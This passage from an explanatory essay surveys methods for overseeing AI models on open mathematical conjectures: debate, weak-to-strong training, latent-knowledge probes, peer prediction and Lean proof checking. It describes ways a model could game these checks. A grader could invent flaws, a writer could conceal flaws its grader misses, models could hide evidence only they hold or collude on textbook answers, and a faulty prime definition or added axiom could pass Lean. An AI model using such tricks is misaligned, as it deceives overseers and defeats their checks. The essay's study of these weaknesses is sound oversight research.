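The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both small models. Since one of the two answers was always right, picking one at random would have scored 50 per cent, and debate did no better than that on average. Disagreement resolution did clearly better. But an overseer who always trusted the better adviser would have done better still, if there had been a way to know which one that was.

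The advisers agreed on at least 96 per cent of the questions. When they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the accuracy came mostly from the advisers. With one pair of advisers, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group of judges, but it was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups, perhaps because stronger judges can learn from watching the models argue.

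Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest. They use the term *agreement trap* for cases where both advisers settle on the wrong answer. A judge who accepts nearly every agreement has no protection against this. In September 2026, two models trained on the same literature could easily have agreed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true.

### People gained and most models didn't

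In a large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair contained the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false statement that it supported some exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words.

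The study had 507 human participants, divided among debate, consultancy and several group procedures, and eight models as judges. These are some of the results for single judges, before and after reading a debate:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
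| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Among people who went through consultancy instead, the figure barely changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The human result is encouraging but smaller than it looks. Before the debate, fewer than 50 per cent of the debate group were right, which is worse than guessing, so more than half of the rise only brought the group up to chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. The margin of error for a group that size is about 10 points either way, so the final figure alone is compatible with guessing. When Carro and colleagues added the people who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3 per cent were right after the debate. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent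 of the time, but they made up only a little over a quarter of the total.

The title is a little too harsh on the models, because most of them already knew the material and had less room to improve, and GPT-5.2 did improve. Carro and colleagues also assigned the judges beliefs before the debates, for example instructing a model to believe that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Given false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. It is hard to know what these figures measure, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if they met strong enough reasons.

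Adding judges helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent after the debates. For the models, no way of combining votes produced a significant gain. Discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to favour mistakes. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, which also had different assigned personalities, those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Copies of the same model are therefore probably a poor source of second opinions on a conjecture.

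### Somebody always had the answers

In all these studies, researchers could score the judges because someone already knew the answers. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that every current experiment of this kind, including their own, is an imperfect stand-in for overseeing a system that knows more than any person. Applying the results to a question nobody can answer is an extrapolation, and its risk depends on the question.

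Debate seems reasonable for a written proof with a mistake in it, because a critic can point to the mistake and the judge can check that line, much as the judges in the programming experiment could run a program on an input where it failed. Elasky and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with checkable answers, and they describe the use of debate on vaguer tasks as an untested hypothesis.

The extrapolation is much weaker for a bare claim about an open conjecture. In the experiments, the debater defending the correct answer had a passage to quote, a fact to recall or a failing case to show. With Goldbach's conjecture, that debater might have no better evidence than the opponent, so we can't use an experiment on supersonic aircraft to predict how judges would do.

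Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic is better than the judge before relying on debate. That check requires questions with known answers, so for open conjectures it has the same weakness as a model's track record. A critic could do well on settled conjectures and badly on open ones.

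## Does honesty learned on checkable questions carry over to the rest?

Debate needs a judge even on the hardest questions. Other methods rely on human judgment only for questions people can answer, or not at all, in the hope that the model will then report what it knows about everything else. In Christiano's terms this is transfer, and he acknowledged that an overseer can't easily tell good transfer from bad.

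### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied transfer with existing models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model as a stand-in for the human overseer. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new questions, so the labels contained its mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do.

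*Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the extent to which the student does better than its teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues measured it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the student's, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If these are 60, 72 and 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between its teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

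When GPT-4 learned from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students predicting which chatbot replies people prefer usually recovered only about 10 per cent. That task is the closest of the three to real oversight, because companies use such predictions as the reward in RLHF.

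Burns and colleagues explain the good results by arguing that a strong model already knows most of what it needs, and the labels only have to draw it out. They also added a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even where the teacher's label contradicted them. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

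The students had probably read human answers to similar questions before the experiment, which would make their knowledge easier to draw out. A smaller test with pictures avoided this problem because the strong models had learned only from unlabelled images. A teacher that was 56.6 per cent accurate produced a student that was 64.2 per cent accurate, against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent, for a PGR of about 0.42. So a weak teacher can sometimes draw out knowledge that the student never saw put into words.

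### No ceiling to measure against

An overseer needs correct answers to calculate any of the three numbers in the PGR, and for open conjectures none are known. The overseer could still count how often the student disagrees with its teacher, but that reveals very little about the student's accuracy. If the teacher is right on 60 per cent of a set of true-or-false questions and the student disagrees with it on 20 per cent, the student's accuracy could be anything from 40 to 80 per cent.

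Correct answers also help researchers choose a method. Burns and colleagues checked their students against the correct answers many times while developing their techniques, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later. They found that training for too long made some students worse, because they began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language questions, but finding that point requires correct answers.

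A 2026 result has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compares people and AI systems at improving weak-to-strong training on a chat task with two small Qwen models. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. Copies of Claude then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had access to an evaluation server. The article's headline also says that the results vanished in production. Even if they hadn't, nobody could build an evaluation server for open conjectures, so a similar search would have no score to improve.

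### Mistakes with a pattern

How much a student improves on its teacher depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose again that there are 1,000 conjectures, 800 of them true, and that two teachers each label about 80 per cent of them correctly. One knows the answers but writes down the wrong one at random a fifth of the time, and the other writes "true" every time.

Suppose the student knows the truth about all of them. Telling the truth matches 80 per cent of either teacher's labels. No other pattern the student could learn would match more of the first teacher's labels, but saying "true" every time would match all of the second's. Training will therefore tend to preserve the student's knowledge with the first teacher and suppress it with the second.

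Burns and colleagues found much the same in experiments. Students trained on randomly flipped labels became far more accurate than the labels. But when the teacher's mistakes were ones the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on the teacher, even though the labels were just as accurate. In an extreme version, they added a sentence giving the teacher's opinion to every question, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

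Human mistakes about open conjectures are much more like the second teacher's, because a model can easily recall the textbook view that most raters share. Burns and colleagues listed this as one of the main ways their set-up was too optimistic. Their student models had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people will say.

Theorists have since tried to explain when a student can outdo its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most explanations give the student some advantage, such as a greater capacity to represent the answer or training that stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the teacher's quality and what the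 training optimises. It also warns against training for too long.

Practical work has focused on deciding which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) points out that students trained by weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct answers. Confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the new questions differ from those the teacher learned on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several teachers and lets the student learn how much weight to give each one. Training starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree, and the student usually ends up giving the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one it is.

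Agreement is a sensible starting point on most subjects, but before October 2026 it would have been a bad one for ETH. Weak-to-strong training would bring out a model's own view of Goldbach's conjecture only if the model treated the raters' mistakes as noise or produced its own view more readily than the experts' view. Neither seems likely for such a famous conjecture.

### From easy questions to hard ones

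An overseer can avoid wrong labels by training the model only on questions with known answers, then asking it harder ones. If what the model learned carries over to the harder questions, researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained models to grade solutions to the easier problems in a set of competition mathematics, then used those models to pick out good solutions to the harder problems.

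Later results are more mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on simple cases of a task also helped with more complex cases for nearly every training method tested, in line with Sun's results. But in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of models had answered them, and found that training on either easy or hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty.

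Burns and colleagues' chess experiment gives an idea of how far the benefit can reach. Chess puzzles, like players, have Elo ratings. Models trained only on easy puzzles, rated below about 1,200, often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than without the extra training, and sometimes slightly worse. Testing them only a little beyond the training range would have led to too much optimism about the harder puzzles.

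An open conjecture may not be harder than a settled one in the way that one chess puzzle is harder than another. The larger problem is that settled conjectures rarely distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because both usually give the same answer. Useful training examples would be results that surprised experts and came out after the model's training text ended. A model whose training text ended in September 2026 would have to label ETH false to be correct, and a human simulator would get it wrong. There are very few such examples.

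### A grader trained on graded proofs

Easy-to-hard generalisation looks more promising when the model has to judge a proof rather than a bare claim. The most detailed account of training a model to do this is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in November 2025. The researchers wanted a grader for natural-language proofs that would work without a reference solution, because open problems don't have one.

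They collected 17,503 problems that asked for proofs, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The grader had to describe any problems it found and give a score of its own. Its reward was

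1 − |its score − the expert's score|,

so it earned 1 for matching the expert and 0 for calling a worthless proof perfect.

Shao and colleagues saw a loophole in this reward. Given a proof with a fatal flaw, the grader could earn full marks by giving it a 0 and inventing a different flaw. They had mathematicians also score some of the grader's reports, and used those scores to train a second model to check whether the problems in a report were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score, so a report with an invented flaw earned little or nothing even if the grade was right. The average quality of the reports, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before.

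The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the grader supplying the reward. The writer also had to assess its own work. The quality of the proof counted for 76 per cent of the reward and the honesty of the self-assessment for 24 per cent:

| Grader's view of the proof | Writer's view of the proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
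| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, for the right reason | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

A writer that has failed to find a proof earns a higher reward by admitting it than by bluffing. But the rewards in the table depend on the grader's view of the proof rather than on whether the proof is correct. If the writer notices a flaw that the grader has missed, admitting it lowers the reward from 1 to 0.76, so the writer has an incentive to be honest only about flaws the grader can find.

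As the writer improved, people found its mistakes harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the grading. They ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second model to check the problems listed in its reports. If enough reports with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no run found a real problem, the proof counted as correct. This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

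Repeating the check is very effective against flaws the grader sometimes catches. If a single run has a 5 per cent chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent runs will all miss it less than 4 per cent of the time. But if the grader never catches a certain kind of flaw, 64 runs are no better than one. The automated procedure would then label a proof with that flaw correct, and the next version of the grader would train on that label.

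The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. But all the problems come from competitions, where solutions are fairly short and an expert can settle any doubt.

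Proofs in research mathematics are harder to judge because there is no agreed mark scheme. OpenAI, for example, was mistakenly confident a few months later in its attempt at the second First Proof problem. A grader like DeepSeek's could help an overseer check an alleged proof of Goldbach's conjecture if it found mistakes in advanced number theory as reliably as it does in olympiad problems. But it could not help if the model believed the conjecture without being able to write down an argument to grade.

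### Looking for truth inside the model

If a model doesn't report what it knows, researchers could try to read it from the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a way to do this without labels, called *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

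The researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's internal activity for both versions. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to turn each record into a probability that the statement is true. Call these p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible on average:

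(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. That alone would allow the probe to answer 50 per cent to everything, so the second term favours confident answers. Here are some possible results for Goldbach's conjecture:

| "Goldbach's conjecture is true" | "Goldbach's conjecture is false" | First term | Second term | Loss |
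|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. If that were the only difficulty, someone could resolve it by checking whether the probe gives a high value to a few known theorems and swapping the labels if it doesn't.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy the same requirement. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 for every conjecture named after a person, and "no" a probability of 1 for all the others. It would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero. The same would be true of a probe that reported what most mathematicians believe. In September 2026 that probe would have been right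 about Pólya's conjecture and every textbook theorem, but wrong about ETH.

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the probes tended to pick up whichever feature was most prominent in the model's internal activity. The researchers expect later methods to have trouble too, for instance in separating what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know. On Goldbach's conjecture, that character might be a typical number theorist.

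Before training the probe, CCS removes the most obvious difference between the two versions, the wording of "yes" and "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method then assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. CCS could identify a model's view of an open conjecture only if this assumption held for open conjectures and the model's own view stood out more than its memory of other people's views.

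### Labels that fit together

A newer method asks for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that make sense together. (Jiaxin Wen also led the study of whether RLHF teaches models to mislead.) They call the method *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), and it scores a set of labels by

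α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To measure mutual predictability, the model estimates the probability of each label given all the others, and the method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The number α, usually between 20 and 50, sets how much predictability counts. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and then adds or changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. Finally, Wen and colleagues train the model on the labels it produced.

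The results were good enough that they suspected a mistake and had a colleague reproduce them independently. These are the accuracies with Llama 3 models:

| Task | Trained on correct labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
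| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The last task is the most interesting for oversight, because people got only about 60 per cent of the answers right. ICM recovered nearly all of the model's ability on it without help from anyone who could do the task well. When Wen and colleagues used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant performed as well on average as one trained with human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and programming.

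The result on misconceptions is weak evidence that ICM can separate truth from what educated writers think, because labels based on either would be almost the same. The correct answers in that test are what well-informed people say, and the model has read plenty of articles that correct the misconceptions. The labels would differ only on questions where educated writers are wrong, and the test contains few or none of those.

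ICM could go wrong with open conjectures. Suppose there are two ways to label 100 of them without contradictions. The first set of labels follows the experts' expectations, and the model can predict each label from the others with a probability of 0.9. The second follows the model's own evidence, and the probability is 0.8. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −10.5 for the first set and −22.3 for the second, so ICM would choose the experts' labels even if the model's own evidence were better.

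Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on poems. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model this rule. ICM did no better than guessing, because it can only find a concept that the model already associates with the question. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work. The model's earlier learning acts as a starting expectation about which patterns of answers are plausible, and labels that fit this expectation are less likely to have arisen by chance. On Goldbach's conjecture, that expectation comes largely from texts that describe the conjecture as probably true.

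Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy for all these methods, including easy-to-hard training. In most test sets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false statements are balanced in number, and the model can answer every question. When they built datasets without these properties, no method did reliably well, and combining methods only partly helped.

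Open conjectures lack all three. Expert opinion is very prominent, mathematicians usually propose conjectures they expect to be true, and a model may have no view on many of them. Trusting ICM's label for Goldbach's conjecture would require a reason to think that the model's own judgement about conjectures was the easiest pattern for it to complete.

### Catching contradictions

Checking answers for consistency can also expose mistakes, even if it can't establish the truth. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in areas where nobody could easily judge the answers directly. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records sometimes got worse over time, and an AI judge that granted bail only after they added a serious crime to the defendant's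 record.

Mathematics offers many such checks because one conjecture often implies another. ETH implies that P ≠ NP, so a model's credence in ETH should never be higher than its credence in P ≠ NP. In September 2026, a model that gave 95 per cent to ETH and 90 per cent to P ≠ NP would have failed the check, and an overseer with no expertise in the field could have noticed. A model that gave 95 per cent to ETH and 99 per cent to P ≠ NP would have passed, even though ETH now appears to be false.

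Failing a consistency check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one or whether the model was dishonest. A model with limited time to reason may not have noticed that the questions were connected. Passing would show what the model believes only if every set of answers other than its real beliefs led to a contradiction. Nobody has derived a contradiction from either answer to an open conjecture.

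### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proposes rewarding each of several models for answers that help to predict what the others will say. The idea, called *peer prediction*, comes from research on how to get honest answers from groups of people.

Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea in a talk with a puzzle about two circles, of radius 1 and 3. How many times does the small one turn as it rolls once around the large one? The answer is 4, because going round the circle adds an extra turn to the obvious 3. The puzzle appeared in an American university entrance exam in 1982, and the people who set it got the answer wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who thinks it is 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. So a person who doesn't know the answer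 can find out who understands the puzzle better by asking people to predict one another's answers.

In the version for AI models, a separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, makes the predictions. It gives a probability for one model's answer, then looks at a second model's answer to the same question and gives a new probability. The second model earns

ln(new probability) − ln(old probability),

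so it gains if its answer made the first model's answer easier to predict.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on about 37,000 questions with known answers. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which made it much less accurate, and then retrained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. It regained most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had 135 million parameters. In other tests, a model that judged answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew.

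A theorem also shows that if all the models start with the same probabilities for how their answers are related, none of them can gain on average by being the only one to lie. If their starting probabilities differ, nearly the same result holds when the group is large and varied enough.

The theorem doesn't cover a model that knows it is alone. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that a given model will call a conjecture true. If another model says "true", the figure rises to 97 per cent, and if it says "false", the figure falls to 60. The second model's rewards are then:

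| Its answer | If the first model says "true" | If the first model says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.02 | −0.51 |
| "False" | −0.46 | +2.08 |

A model that has found strong evidence against the conjecture does better to say "false" if there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that the first model will also say "false". If it is sure that no other model has the evidence, it does better to say "true". Qiu and colleagues recognise that a model may not be rewarded for information that only it has. They suggest using a larger and more varied group, so that a model can't be sure it is the only one with the evidence, but they describe this as more of a heuristic than a solution.

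Peer prediction would therefore reveal a model's view of Goldbach's conjecture only if the model thought that others might have reached the same view. This is plausible, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apparently disproved ETH on the same day. But if only one model had doubted ETH a few weeks earlier, it would have had good reason not to report its doubts.

The models might also all give the textbook answer. Each answer would then be completely predictable, so every model would earn zero, which is less than they could earn if they were all honest. But no model could do better by changing only its own answer, so training that began with all of them giving the textbook answer might never change that. Qiu and colleagues leave the wider problem of collusion open.

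## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

When several models agree that a conjecture is true, they may only be repeating the textbook view. A machine-checkable proof avoids this problem, but the computer checks only what is written in the formal language, so an overseer needs to know what that includes.

### Inside a Lean file

Lean's users write definitions, statements and proofs in a language with exact rules. They also share a large library called Mathlib, which already defines all the ideas in Goldbach's conjecture. It takes two lines to write the conjecture down:

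```
def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

The statement in English is that every even natural number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean accepts these lines, but this shows only that the statement is well formed, because Lean also accepts well-formed statements that are false.

A theorem has a statement before the sign `:=` and a proof after it. This one says that 98 is the sum of two primes:

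```
theorem ninety_eight : ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 98 :=
  ⟨19, 79, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof supplies 19 and 79, then uses the arithmetic command `norm_num` to show that both are prime and that they add up to 98. The proof would fail with 17 and 81, because 81 isn't prime.

The command writes out its reasoning in very small steps, and a fairly small program called the *kernel* checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The command itself therefore doesn't have to be reliable.

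Users can also write `sorry` in place of a proof, as in the first example in overreacted's beginner introduction, *The Math Is Haunted*. Lean then gives a warning but lets the user continue as if the statement were proved. A finished proof must not contain `sorry`.

### What an overseer still has to trust

Four things could still be wrong after Lean has accepted a proof:

- The kernel might have a bug that lets a false proof through. Lean has had at least one, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says there are surely others, but expects them to let false proofs through extremely rarely.
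- The proof might rest on a bad axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A model could add Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a leftover `sorry` appears on the list too.
- A definition might not mean what its name suggests.
- The formal statement might not be the question people meant to ask. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this *specification risk* and make it the human's responsibility.

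For the Riemann proof, people took several steps to rule out the first two. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the checking programs have been formally proven never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel also checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result uses.

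Software could only partly help with the other two. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. But people had decided, before the proof existed, that Mathlib's statement was the right one.

The overseer therefore has much less to check than the whole proof. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture might run to millions of lines, but the overseer would only have to read the two lines above and the definitions they depend on.

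### How to prove Goldbach's conjecture in one line

People often describe a prime as a number that can be divided by 1 and itself, leaving out the word "only". Suppose a model copies that description into Lean, where an upright bar means "divides":

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := 1 ∣ p ∧ p ∣ p
```

Every number passes this test. If the model states Goldbach's conjecture with `IsPrime` in place of Mathlib's definition, it can prove the statement by writing each even number n as 1 + (n − 1), such as 100 = 1 + 99. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because it is valid for the statement given. But the theorem would look almost exactly like the real conjecture, so an overseer who read only that line could easily miss the mistake.

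Users can prove a different statement from the one they claim to have proved, by accident or on purpose. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that a different theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Some mistakes make a statement false instead of trivial. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would do little harm if an overseer accepted only proofs, since no proof could succeed, but an overseer who also accepted disproofs would receive a very easy one.

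Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems accepts both proofs and disproofs. An AI system translated 18 of the statements into Lean, and Epoch AI, whose staff aren't Lean experts, was still looking for more experts to review them when it published the benchmark. If training rewarded a model whenever Lean accepted its answer, the model would also be rewarded for finding mistakes in the statements.

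Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem says, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

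He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition could easily leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. A successful proof is much weaker evidence that the definitions in an open conjecture are right, since nobody knows in advance that the correct statement can be proved. With the faulty definition of a prime, the proof of Goldbach's conjecture succeeds because of the mistake.

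A machine-checked proof isn't always meant to establish a paper's main result. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 Lean proofs that accompanied OpenAI's manuscripts in October 2026 don't state the corresponding manuscript's main theorem, though OpenAI never said they did.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematicians have disagreed about whether a proof that passed Lean's checks in September 2026 answered the question they cared about. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν (its internal friction), the main equation is

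∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and an outside force f, such as stirring. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Its official description lets a solver prove any one of four statements:

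| Statement | Where the fluid is | What the solver must prove | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth flow always lasts for ever | None |
| B | Space that repeats in every direction | Smooth flow always lasts for ever | None |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth flow can break down | Allowed, if smooth |
| D | Space that repeats in every direction | Smooth flow can break down | Allowed, if smooth |

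OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found a proof. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. It assigned groups of AI agents to all the open ones, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove the Navier–Stokes claim. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, which took about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

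The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

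OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spins faster as it shrinks. The fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

### Why the outside force matters

If the force did not have to be smooth, a blow-up would be easy to produce. Anyone could write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and solve for the force f. Usually f would become infinite as well. For example, a particle with mass 1 and speed 1/(1 − t) at time t needs a force of 1/(1 − t)². At t = 0.99 the speed is 100 and the force is 10,000, and both grow without limit as t approaches 1.

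The large terms in the equation for a fluid's motion can cancel one another. OpenAI's model found a flow in which they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth while the speed grows without limit. The model built on the work of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blow-ups by adding together infinitely many layers of smooth flow. Each layer's force was smooth but the total force was not, so their results did not solve the Clay problem.

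Besides finding one flow that blows up, a proof of C or D must also show that no other flow with the same starting conditions and force stays smooth. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page for its Lean files, the theorem is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which *no* smooth solution lasts for ever. C rules out only smooth solutions with bounded energy.

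Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* points out that most experts write the problem without an outside force, because they assumed the force made no difference. OpenAI's result leaves that version open. C and A can both be true, since a fluid might blow up under a chosen force but always stay smooth without one. So the Lean statement can match Clay's official wording and still not be the question many mathematicians had in mind, and software cannot determine which of the two questions matters.

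A second formal statement can at least guard against mistakes in the first. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives its own Lean versions of all four statements. An overseer who doubted OpenAI's version could ask for a proof of DeepMind's instead.

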